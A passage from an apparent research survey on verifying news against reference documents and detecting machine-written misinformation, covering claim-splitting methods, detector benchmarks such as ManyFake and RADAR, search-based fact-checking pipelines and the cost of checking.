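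They collected 500 names, each shared by several people (4.6 on average), and gave the models Wikipedia passages to write from. Their modified scoring method, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks all its claims against that page alone.

Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

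| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama beat Tulu on the first measure and lost on the second. It mostly copied sentences from the passages, which kept individual facts accurate but did not keep facts about different people separate. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but gave Llama 86.4%, so it missed some cases where facts about different people were merged. All three models are old, and newer ones may mix up different people less often.

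Decontextualization doesn't help with Dick Hanley, because the full name is ambiguous, but it can help where names differ slightly. Suppose a court report covers the brothers Mark and Paul Reed. Mark faces a new charge, and Paul once went to prison for fraud. An article that writes "Reed" throughout could make readers think Mark went to prison. The verifier can reject that claim if the splitter writes it as readers would understand it, "Mark Reed went to prison for fraud", but will pass it if the splitter leaves the name as "Reed".

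### From supported claims to a faithful article

Claim-by-claim checking relies on a short argument:

1. The document supports every claim in the article.
2. If a document supports every claim in an article, it supports what the article tells its readers.
3. So the article is faithful to the document.

The examples above show that the second premise is false. Chiang and Lee point out that FActScore and similar measures rely on the same assumption, but about truth rather than support. They illustrate the problem with two true statements, that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan and that Tokyo has about 14 million people, which become nonsense when joined by "because".

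The premise would hold if "support" meant proof, the split into claims kept every link, and each name referred to the same person throughout. A document that proves A and proves B also proves A and B together, so a fully supported article would then contain no statement that the document failed to prove. The Mount Fuji sentence breaks the condition about links, and the Dick Hanley example breaks the one about names.

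A reference document can support a news claim without proving it, so a claim that passes its check may still be wrong. These small doubts add up over many claims, as false alarms do, so a long article can pass every check and still probably contain an error.

The Harwick articles would mislead readers even if every claim were proved, because they contain no false sentence or faulty link and readers draw the false conclusion themselves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods, since a logically sound claim can still lead readers to infer more than the evidence supports. The survey also found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

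### Writing out what an article implies

A defender of the method can reply that implied statements are statements too. Someone can write them down and check them like any other claim:

- The mayor spoke of new pipes before residents complained.
- People in Harwick have fallen ill from the water.
- One man called Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

A verifier with the right document should reject the last of these and flag the first two, although a strict one might label those two "not mentioned" rather than "contradicted". TRACER is based on this idea, as is D-FActScore in a different form. The reply is right that the verifier needs no new abilities, but it doesn't explain where the extra claims come from.

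A program can generate the claims about order mechanically, one for each pair of neighbouring events in the article. These are enough to catch any reordering, because a list that is out of order always has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round. In the Harwick article, that pair is the mayor's remark and the complaints. The check fails if the document doesn't give the order of the two events in the reversed pair. An article with 20 events needs 19 of these checks, while comparing every pair would take 190. If a verifier correctly passes 99% of faithful claims and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 17% of faithful articles with 19 checks, and on about 85% with 190.

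Identities are also fairly easy to check. The program can group the claims by the person they seem to describe, then check that one person in the document fits them all.

Omissions are much harder to check, because every article leaves out many facts. Splitting the reference document into claims, as Zhang did with reference answers, would help show what the article omitted, but someone must then decide which omissions matter. A checker can use TRACER's test, which is to write down the article's message, add the missing fact, and ask whether the message still holds. If the message is that people in Harwick are getting sick from their water, the omitted sentence about illness undermines it, but the order in which the city sampled the homes does not.

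The test works only if the message has been identified correctly, and one article can convey several. A resident of the district may conclude that the tap water is dangerous, while a voter may conclude that the city acted promptly and a parent that children are ill. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single clear message and that real claims may be vague or carry several at once. Their data also avoid the problem, because PolitiFact's journalists had already decided what each claim implied. The study of news previews used two models to identify the message and discarded every case on which they disagreed, but an editor has to rule on those cases too.

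Two careful editors could disagree about the Harwick omission. One would restore the sentence about illness because readers of a story about lead will worry about their health. The other might leave it out because a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody is ill, and the sentence could reassure people too much. A program can show them the missing sentence and the message it affects.

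## Detecting machine-written misinformation

Many tools that screen news for misinformation use no reference document and give one verdict on the whole article. Some judge style, meaning word choice and sentence patterns, while others judge content. Claim-by-claim checking judges content, and it needs a reference document, a splitter and a verifier. Checking style takes much less effort, so it would be the obvious choice if it worked.

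### The case for style

The argument for detecting misinformation by its style starts with research on people who lie. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which classifiers learn to recognise the wording that gives away a writer's false story. Other researchers use wording to identify authors, as in a 1963 study that used word counts to predict who had written a set of historical documents.

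Text written by language models also has patterns that classifiers detect well. Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish purely human New York Times articles from ones that GPT-2, an early language model, had extended. It was 95% accurate, even when GPT-2 had written only a single sentence.

Supporters can add that a style classifier needs no evidence, so it can judge a story seconds after publication, before anyone has confirmed or denied it. Style can also help investigators trace a campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compares documents from a real influence campaign with articles from Ouest-France, a large French daily, to establish whether a model wrote the campaign's documents and, if so, what kind of model. Those documents included leaked prompts and repeated passages.

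Machine authorship is also associated with errors. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. They then checked 100 articles labelled as machine-written and 100 labelled as human, and found invented claims, such as fabricated quotations and wrong statistics, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) cites earlier research that found more machine-modified text on misinformation sites than on mainstream ones.

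### Honest newsrooms use the same models

Schuster and colleagues object that style can show who or what wrote a text but not whether it is true. People may write differently when they lie, but a language model writes in much the same way whether its sentence is true or false. If honest writers also use models, a classifier that recognises machine text can't distinguish their work from machine-written misinformation.

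Researchers tested whether Grover, a 2019 model that can both write news articles and detect machine-written ones, could also detect false information in news stories. In the first test, Grover answered questions about CNN stories. The researchers sorted the answers into true and false and attached one to each story, and the detector had to pick out the stories with false answers. In the second test, a program reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding and removing words such as "not".

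| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person's answer and a machine's answer | 83% |
| A machine's true answer and its false answer | 71% |
| An original article and one with 2 reversed statements | 53% |
| An original article and one with 10 reversed statements | 65% |

Guessing would score about 50% in each of the last three rows. Even the 71% overstates the detector's ability, because false answers tended to be longer and a classifier that used only length scored 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

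Schuster and colleagues also gave the question-and-answer test to two volunteers. The one who saw only the text had an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, while the one who could look things up scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other results.

Grover and GPT-2 are primitive by today's standards, but the objection has become stronger since, because many honest writers now use models. Pangram labelled 9% of the articles in the newspaper study as partly or wholly machine-written. The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 28% for weather stories and 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish. A rule against machine-written text would therefore affect small local papers and the Spanish-language press most.

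Labels wouldn't solve the problem of detecting machine-written misinformation, since few newsrooms use them. Russell and colleagues looked at 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

By the same figures, authorship would be a poor test for errors. About 5% of the articles in the collection were wholly machine-written and about 91% were human-written. If the two samples of 100 are typical, people wrote about two-thirds of the articles with invented claims, leaving aside articles of mixed authorship. An editor who rejected everything machine-written would miss all the human-written ones, and 59% of the rejected articles would contain no invented claims. The estimate is rough because only five human articles in the sample had errors. Some of the team also work for the company that sells Pangram, although outside researchers found that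 Pangram wrongly flags fewer than one human text in a thousand.

Detection by style can still link texts to one another and to a kind of model, which is the role *Propaganda Forensics* gives it. These links are useful to an investigator who already suspects a network of sites.

### Models that judge by genre

A large language model can examine an article's style and use general knowledge to judge whether the story is plausible, even without a reference document. Judging plausibility introduces its own bias. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models only the text of 1,800 genuine articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity stories, and asked whether each was real or fake.

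| Model | Real entertainment stories called fake | Real hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, rarely called genuine stories fake and showed no meaningful gap between the two kinds of story, so only some models have the bias.

To test whether tone was the cause, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as sober hard news with the same facts. DeepSeek's share of false alarms stayed at 10%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. The models seem to react to the kind of story more than to its wording. Lai also examined 85 false alarms and found that the most common reason was that the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In others, its output expressed distrust of entertainment journalism.

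When Lai prompted DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news, it corrected half of its false alarms and still caught only about half of the fake stories, as many as before. The same instruction made little difference to GPT-5.2's results. DeepSeek's judgments were also unstable. When Lai repeated the original prompt for the 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake, the model's answer changed on 94.

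Genre should matter much less to a verifier with a reference document, although Lai didn't test this. The verifier can check whether a couple's statement announces a separation in June without deciding whether gossip columns are trustworthy.

### A rewritten story and its original

Claim checks work especially well on misinformation made when someone has a model rewrite a genuine report with some facts changed and publishes the result as news, because the original still exists and an editor can often find it. *Propaganda Forensics* describes this use of models to rewrite existing press material as propaganda, which is already called "slopaganda".

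Readers can't be relied on to notice machine-written misinformation. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten people to judge news items by their own impressions. They recognised 41% of false items that people had written, but only 24% of false items that ChatGPT had rewritten in a calmer and more serious style. They recognised at most 10% of items that ChatGPT had invented without any instruction to deceive, with errors in details such as names, dates and quotations. All the items were false, so the test doesn't measure how often people distrust true ones.

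In that experiment, ChatGPT changed the tone of the false story but kept its claims. If someone used the earlier, human-written version of the story as the reference, every claim in the rewrite would be marked as supported. The reference has to be the genuine report, and it's easy to pick the wrong one when several versions circulate.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, measured how much related reporting helps a detector. They trained two programs against each other for five rounds. One rewrote real articles in the same tone with altered facts, and the other learned to recognise the rewrites. The alterations fell into five categories:

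- a different person, place or organisation
- a wrong number or date
- a reversed outcome
- a false cause
- invented supporting detail

In one example, the genuine report says that police did not yet know the cause of an explosion. The rewrite says that a badly sealed gas line caused it and cites a city inspector as the source. Checking the rewrite claim by claim against the genuine report would flag the claim about the gas line.

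Without evidence, the detector's AUC was between 60% and 68%, depending on which model wrote the fakes (guessing gives 50%). When the detector also received the three most similar passages from a database of 811,000 news articles, its AUC rose to between 74% and 76%. On fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training, the passages raised the AUC from about 61% to 69%.

The gain from evidence depended on how closely the passages matched the article. Ma and colleagues sorted the articles by how much wording they shared with the best passage. Evidence didn't help when the overlap was below a quarter, but added 9 to 11 points when it was higher. A report of the same event is therefore much more useful than loosely related coverage.

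Ma and colleagues removed exact copies of the original articles from the database, as well as everything from the same outlet. A newsroom that holds the original has better evidence than their detector did. But even the group with the closest matches reached an AUC of only 65%, so having the evidence isn't enough. The detector was a small classifier that took the article and the passages together as input and output one verdict, without comparing individual claims, so the experiment doesn't show how much a claim-by-claim comparison would add.

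### Thirty rewrites in a row

Stories are often rewritten many times, and each rewrite can move a little further from the source. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, studied this by having GPT-4o play 21 personas, including a young parent, a conservative religious leader, a lifestyle influencer, a medical expert and an investigative journalist. They passed ten news articles of 100 to 200 words through chains of 30 rewrites, in which each persona saw only the previous version.

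An auditor, also a language model, checked every version with ten factual questions about the original article. This is a form of the question-and-answer checking used on summaries. The measure has three parts:

1. The misinformation index of a version is the number of questions, from 0 to 10, whose correct answer the auditor can no longer find in it.
2. The propagation rate of a chain is the average index over its 30 rewrites.
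3. A rate of up to 1 counts as "factual error", a rate above 1 and up to 3 as "lie", and anything higher as "propaganda".

The team ran 210 chains in which one persona did all the rewriting, and another 210 with the personas in random order.

| Chains | Factual error | Lie | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persona throughout | 47 | 97 | 66 |
| Mixed personas | 13 | 18 | 179 |

The top tier was reached by 31% of the single-persona chains and 85% of the mixed ones. The young parent had the worst average, at 5.5, while the medical expert, the investigative journalist and the neutral news agency all stayed below 2. In many of the ten worst single-persona chains, the index jumped between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high. The topic also mattered, and one article about education barely changed in most chains.

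The mixed chains probably did poorly because a single careless rewriter can drop a fact that later rewriters never see. Each mixed chain has 30 places, so it almost certainly includes several of the personas that distort most. Yet in a few mixed chains the index fell from as high as 5 to 1 or 0. Either later personas guessed the missing facts correctly or the auditor judged vague wording inconsistently.

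The names of the tiers promise more than the measure delivers. The water notice would yield ten natural questions, such as when residents complained, how many homes the city sampled and who mentioned May. Consider this rewrite:

> Harwick found too much lead in 12 homes and has asked the people who live there to drink bottled water.

A version that answers about three of the ten questions has an index of about 7. A chain of such versions would count as propaganda, even if every word were true. A version that kept all ten answers but added an invented cover-up would score 0. The index measures how much of the original is lost, so a newsroom that also wants to catch inventions needs a claim check, which measures how much of the new version the original supports.

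Simulation allows comparisons that would be impossible with real people, because the same article can go through hundreds of chains under identical conditions. In this simulation, GPT-4o's distortions accumulate and depend on the role it plays. Each version of a rewritten news article is therefore best checked against the first one, because thirty small changes could each pass a comparison with the version just before.

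The simulation can't show how much real people distort the news. Most people who share a story don't rewrite it, and a model that plays a religious leader may exaggerate what religious leaders are like. Maurya and colleagues used ten articles and one model, so the 85% figure applies to GPT-4o under their instructions. They acknowledge that their chains lack a real social network's structure, corrections and breaking news.

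### ManyFake

Tools without a reference document have the most trouble detecting fakes that are mostly true. To measure this, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) built ManyFake, a benchmark described in *Many Ways to Be Fake*. It has 6,798 fake news articles based on claims rated by the fact-checking site Snopes. One article reports that the Three Stooges, an American comedy act, performed at halftime at the first Super Bowl in 1967.

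Language models wrote the articles using six strategies and then polished them, for example by adding true facts or invented authorities. In half of the set, a model revised one draft repeatedly (iterative refinement). In the other half, it wrote several versions and chose the most convincing. Each detector was a language model that read the article and judged whether it was fake. The table shows the share of fakes caught in the iterative-refinement half.

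| Kind of fake | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story built around a false statement | 95% | 88% | 29% |
| Story invented on a given topic | 92% | 67% | 10% |
| Invented context around a claim | 78% | 56% | 2% |
| False story in the style of a real article | 75% | 64% | 12% |
| True facts with slight distortions | 66% | 52% | 2% |
| True claim in the wrong context | 66% | 47% | 2% |

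Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 were set to reason before answering. GPT-4o, released in 2024, missed almost everything that mixed truth with falsehood, so progress has been fast and newer models may already do better. But the kinds of misinformation rank in a similar order of difficulty for all three models. In the half where the model chose among versions, Gemini 3 Flash caught 95% of the stories built around a falsehood and 61% of those with slight distortions.

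Articles polished with true facts or a more journalistic style were harder to detect than articles polished with invented authorities or extra background. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detector can identify an invented authority as false.

Every article in ManyFake is fake, so these are hit rates, and the team didn't measure false alarms. A detector that called everything fake would score 100% in every row. In Lai's study, Gemini 3 Flash rarely rejected genuine articles, which is somewhat reassuring, but the instructions, texts and reasoning setting were different.

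With real hard news, GPT-5.2 caught 66% of slightly distorted articles but also rejected 12% of genuine ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 articles were slightly distorted, more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

These detectors already judge content to a large extent. When Wang and colleagues analysed the explanations Gemini 3 Flash gave for its correct verdicts, the most common reasons were wrong facts and wrong names. The model must have compared the article with what it remembered from training, which works for the first Super Bowl but can't work for a water notice from last week. Snopes has also published verdicts on the underlying claims, and some may have been in the models' training data. Results on fresh local news could therefore be worse.

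### What a reference document could add

The gap between 95% and 66% is a gap in evidence as much as in skill, and a reference document would close some of it. How much depends on the kind of fake:

- Slight distortions would benefit most. The genuine report contains the right number, name or outcome, so the altered claim should come back as contradicted.
- A true claim in the wrong context would also benefit, provided that the splitter keeps the claim attached to its time and place. Otherwise the claim passes, as it should, and the context is merely "not mentioned".
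- Invented context would mostly come back as "not mentioned", and so would the true facts added in polishing.
- A story built on nothing has no original to compare with. Detectors did best on these anyway.

Wang and colleagues didn't give their detectors the original reports, so we don't know how the 66% would change if they had. Results from other studies vary widely. The best models judged 97% of Demir and Canbaz's claims about court decisions correctly but found only 67% of the errors in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' news summaries. ManyFake articles are also several hundred words long, so false alarms can add up.

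Some of the remaining misses may be correct judgments, because Wang and colleagues define an article as fake by how they produced it, without checking each claim. Two researchers reviewed 480 drafts and flagged 49, including some in which the model had corrected the falsehood it was supposed to spread. The team filtered out most such cases and estimates that 96% of the remaining drafts meet its standard.

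### What reaches fact-checkers

Most of the AI-made falsehoods that fact-checkers deal with are not articles, unlike the fakes made in laboratories. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) covers 112 checks by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, from January 2025 to March 2026. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of everything Full Fact checked in that period. The figure would have been 8% a year earlier.

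Of the 112 items, 66 were videos and 46 were still images. Only two featured text from a chatbot. Seventy-one items involved politics, often through a fake video or voice recording of a politician announcing a nonexistent policy, such as a fine for using the heating after 9 pm. Twenty-two items had at least a million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 46 could contribute to specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

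These numbers depend on what Full Fact chose to check. It favours claims that spread widely or could do harm, rarely publishes inconclusive investigations, and takes many cases from Facebook and Instagram. The role of AI was certain in only 33 of the 112. The small number of texts is also weak evidence that machine-written articles are rare, because a plausible article with one altered fact is less likely to draw a complaint than a video of the prime minister saying something absurd. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed campaigns, cites reports from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others about state-backed misuse of their own models.

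Full Fact's staff check both style and content. Their most common evidence was a glitch, such as a soldier with three hands or an unnatural pause in a voice, which appeared in 68 cases. In 63 cases something in the item contradicted verified facts, and in 60 they relied on the absence of any credible report of the event. Watermarks, signals that some AI tools add to their output, appeared in 36. Glitches are becoming rarer as the tools improve, so detection depends more on comparison with other sources.

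Claim checking could help with more of this material than the two chatbot texts, because forty of the videos had suspected machine-made speech that a program could transcribe and split into claims. A fabricated announcement has no original to check against, so the best available reference would be the government's own list of announcements. The check would label the fine for heating "not mentioned", which would be strong evidence that it was fabricated, because a government could hardly impose a national fine without announcing it.

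## When no reference document is supplied

Most suspect articles arrive without a reference document. An editor who receives the Harwick story by email may not know that the city published a notice. If the editor quickly finds it on the city's website, the check can go ahead as before. Otherwise, a program can search for evidence, usually on the web. The verifier then compares each claim with documents that nobody has chosen to trust, so a "supported" verdict is weaker evidence of truth than it was with the city's notice.

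### From claim to evidence

Niu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *VeraCT Scan*, describe a typical program, which they built at the news company NewsBreak:

1. GPT-4 Turbo picks out the article's main claim and its other important ones, and words each so that it makes sense alone.
2. It writes up to three search queries per claim.
3. Google and NewsBreak's own news search engine run the queries.
4. GPT-4 Turbo compares the claim with each result and labels the result "support", "negate" or "baseless". The last label covers results that mention the claim only partly or not at all.
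5. A small classifier combines these labels with NewsBreak's credibility ratings of the publishers and estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

Human reviewers found that GPT-4 Turbo got about 80% of the labels in step 4 right. But the earlier steps can go wrong too, and then the verifier checks the claim against the wrong text.

A search query needs enough context. If the query for "pipe replacement will begin in May" leaves out the city and the year, the search will return results about roadworks in other towns. Tests in *PASS-FC* (2025) showed that dates matter and that searching in several languages finds evidence that a search in one language misses. In *ZoFia*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extract the most important names from an article and require every search result to relate to all of them. This keeps out unrelated stories, but a single invented name could leave the search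 with no results even if the rest of the article is accurate.

Researchers disagree about which sources to prefer. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a program that goes to primary sources first, as professional fact-checkers do. Other programs rely on mainstream news. Wu and colleagues exclude news sites from their web search because these may carry copies of the story being checked. Otherwise, a false report copied by ten sites would seem to have ten independent confirmations. For the water story, the city's notice is clearly the best source, but no general rule identifies the best source for every story.

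Even a good page can mislead if the program reads only a snippet of it. In one test, GPT-4o checked a claim that the pianist Bruce Liu had played Chopin's First Piano Concerto in the final of a 2021 competition. It called the claim false because a snippet mentioned the Second Concerto.

### Ninety-two false reports

That mistake comes from *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), which measured what search adds to fact-checking. The researchers had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write 92 news reports from prompts that each contained a falsehood. Some prompts described impossible events, such as the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers after his death. Others described very unlikely events, or real events with the wrong date, place or people. The researchers extracted 1,337 checkable claims by hand and added any missing names and dates, so automatic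 splitting caused none of the errors.

When GPT-4o judged 92 whole articles without searching, it called 73 false and 11 accurate, and gave no verdict on 8. Its explanation was wrong for 10 of the 73.

To test search, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to five search results for each of the 697 claims from its own articles. The correct verdicts below include a few with faulty explanations.

| GPT-4o's verdicts | Without search | With search |
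|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% |
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Correct on the 165 true claims | 87% | 68% |
| Correct on the 532 false claims | 39% | 72% |

With search, GPT-4o gave a verdict much more often. This helped with the false claims, most of which it had left undecided without search, but GPT-4o also rejected 24 true claims, up from 4. Among the claims it accepted as true, the share that were false rose from 17% to 38%. Both shares would be lower for ordinary news, which contains far fewer false claims than this set.

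Irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts reached with search, faulty reasoning caused 27, and a lack of results caused 10. In one case of faulty reasoning, the claim was that the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka was the second seed at a tournament. GPT-4o first called this false, then argued that a player ranked second is normally the second seed, and finally called the claim accurate.

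Claims from local stories were much harder to check than claims from national or international ones. Without search, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a wrong explanation or no verdict on 80% of the local claims, compared with 39% of the others. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because big events are better documented in models' training data.

All of these models date from 2024. Current models can search repeatedly and open the pages they find, so they would probably make fewer of the errors that come from snippets. Better models will help less with local news, where there may be no page to find.

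### Curated evidence and the open web

Since irrelevant results caused most of the harm, a newsroom might expect better verdicts from a smaller collection of reliable documents. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels, where 1 is perfect.

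Models without search or extra reasoning scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did not consistently beat the standard ones. Where they scored higher, the gain averaged 0.06, and one Gemini reasoning model scored 0.03 lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

For the curated test, the team summarised about 24,000 PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries most similar to the claim. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with nine summaries. The summaries also raised the scores of the GPT models that could already search the web, by 0.16 and 0.24.

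DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information, rather than the ability to reason about it. Their test is too easy to show this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the top three results 96% of the time. A model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. The open-web test has a milder version of the same problem, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on 46% of the claims.

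So the experiment mostly shows that models can recognise a claim that a fact-checker has already judged. That is useful because false stories keep coming back. But DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news, where a newsroom has no verdict to look up yet.

Curation also raises the question of who chooses the sources. The sites that GPT models cited most often had high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences. DeVerna and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the search engines or the supply of reliable sources caused this, but they warn that it could reduce trust in the verdicts.

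### Claims less than a day old

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a program for checking stories that nobody has checked yet. It searches the web for related news reports and uses language models to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. On existing benchmarks it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, better than comparable earlier systems.

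Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. The larger gain from relevance fits Yao and colleagues' finding that irrelevant results caused most of the wrong verdicts.

RealTiCheck also has to combine reports that differ. A majority vote often did worse than a threshold, which passes a claim if a set share of the evidence supports it. For example, a claim supported by four out of ten reports would pass a 25% threshold but fail a majority vote. This may be because reports of the same event leave out different details, and a report that omits a detail doesn't contradict it.

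To test RealTiCheck realistically, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. With a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed that 88% of the claims RealTiCheck passed had support. With a threshold of 25%, its F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. This rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of its apparent errors were on claims the fact-checkers disagreed about.

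These results are good for such recent claims, but a program that marked every claim as supported would score 0.82 on a set where 70% of the claims were supported. The fact-checkers judged the claims by the evidence available that day, so the scores measure agreement with their verdicts, not with what later proved true.

A program that checks recent news must also judge each claim as of the right date. A claim made on 10 March that nobody in Harwick has reported an illness may be correct, even if a report from 12 March describes one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested systems on 1,913 Japanese claims and found that only some of the systems took account of a stated reference time.

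### Events that no document mentions

Invented events are especially hard to check because no original report exists to contradict them. A model may reject the strangest ones as implausible, as the detectors in the ManyFake test did with most wholly invented stories. But when the invention is plausible, such as a small-town rave, a search program has nothing to compare it with.

Models tend to treat the absence of evidence as grounds for a verdict. The search by Yao and colleagues found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. It was right on 64, but three-quarters of all the claims in the set were false, so a guess of "false" was likely to be right. The prompt may have encouraged guessing because it introduced search results and then listed none. Wu and colleagues warn that a single model easily slips from judging whether a report is true to judging whether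 a search can find it.

How much silence proves depends on how likely the search was to find a report if the event had happened. Call that chance q. If a search never finds reports of events that didn't happen, then:

odds that the claim is true after an empty search = odds before × (1 − q)

Suppose an editor starts 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) in each of three claims, and every search finds nothing. The values of q are invented for illustration.

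| Claim | Chance that a search would find a report (q) | Probability that the claim is true after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Two children in Harwick have fallen ill | 20% | 88% |
| Harwick has closed all its schools | 95% | 31% |
| A volcano has erupted near Worcester, Massachusetts | 99.99% | Less than 0.1% |

GPT-4 wrote the volcano story in response to a one-line request from Yao and colleagues. Nobody would start out 90% confident in the story, but the lack of other reports would refute it even for a reader who did. Worcester has about 200,000 people, and an eruption nearby would appear on seismographs, flight maps and thousands of phones within minutes. A lack of other reports is weaker evidence against the story of the two sick children, because their parents, a doctor and the reporter might be the only people who know about them.

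A lack of reports is strong evidence that an event didn't happen when a real event would have left public traces, enough time has passed for them to appear, and the search covered the places and languages where they would be. An editor can test the search by looking for a similar event that did happen. If the search misses last year's school closures in Harwick, finding nothing about this year's is weak evidence that they didn't happen. Full Fact's staff relied on the absence of credible reports in more than half of their cases involving AI, but many of those were supposed announcements by national politicians, which other news organisations would have covered if they were real.

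A program that flags every claim it can't find elsewhere would also penalise exclusive stories. The first report of a scandal has no other report to support it, and small local papers often cover events that nobody else does. The program should therefore return "not mentioned" for such claims and separately estimate how much coverage a true event would have received.

Searching for the people in a story may work better than searching for the event. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models produce 5,880 false or misleading articles, half invented from a topic and half rewritten from real reports. In the invented articles, between 52% and 90% of the institutions were real, depending on the model, but only 5% to 36% of the people were. At most 6% of the contact details were genuine, and the models often reused telephone numbers beginning 202-555, which look like Washington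 office numbers. A government spokesperson normally appears on an official website or in earlier coverage, so an empty search for that person is stronger evidence that the story is invented than an empty search for a local event.

The rewritten articles cause the opposite problem, because a search can confirm much of their content. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and found support for between 25% and 83% of the claims in the rewrites, depending on how they had prompted the writing model. A checker still needs the original report to find the altered part.

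### What a check costs

Huang and colleagues also found that writing a false article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article, so the ratio varied mainly because the writing models differ in price.

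About two-thirds of the cost of checking went on web searches, at 2.5 cents each, or between four and five searches per article. A cheaper verifier therefore reduces only the remaining third. With a reference document, the decision model Jev can judge 40 claims for about a fifth of a cent, but without one, checking still includes the cost of searching.

*FIRE* (2024) describes a program that searches only when the model is unsure. Compared with other systems, it cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 and model costs by a factor of 7.6. If the same savings applied to Huang and colleagues' articles, a check would cost about 1.5 cents, roughly as much as writing the article. The savings would probably be smaller, because a model that skips the search relies on what it learned in training, which can't include last week's events.

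Checkers may be able to keep up even at a ratio of 12 or 169 to 1. One check can serve every reader of an article, and most false articles reach few readers, so a newsroom can concentrate on those that spread. At 18 cents each, checking 1,000 articles a day would cost about $180. But polished fakes that cite real institutions look important, and Huang and colleagues warn that they can take up checking time that editors need for other stories.

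Human time costs far more than searches. According to Arya and colleagues, a professional fact-check can take hours or days, so a program that does most of the research could save money even at current search prices. Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, reports such savings. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an AI agent that checked 82 photos from the social network X overnight without supervision in November 2026.

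One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would go on sale in June 2005. It also found an interview indicating that the singers first met around 2009. Many of the other checks used older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures.

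Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process. The evidence is one expert's view of their own tool, with no count of its errors, and it concerns photos rather than articles. Caulfield also says that people still need to validate the results. Validation matters because wrong verdicts can do harm. DeVerna and colleagues cite an experiment in which inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks made people worse at judging headlines.

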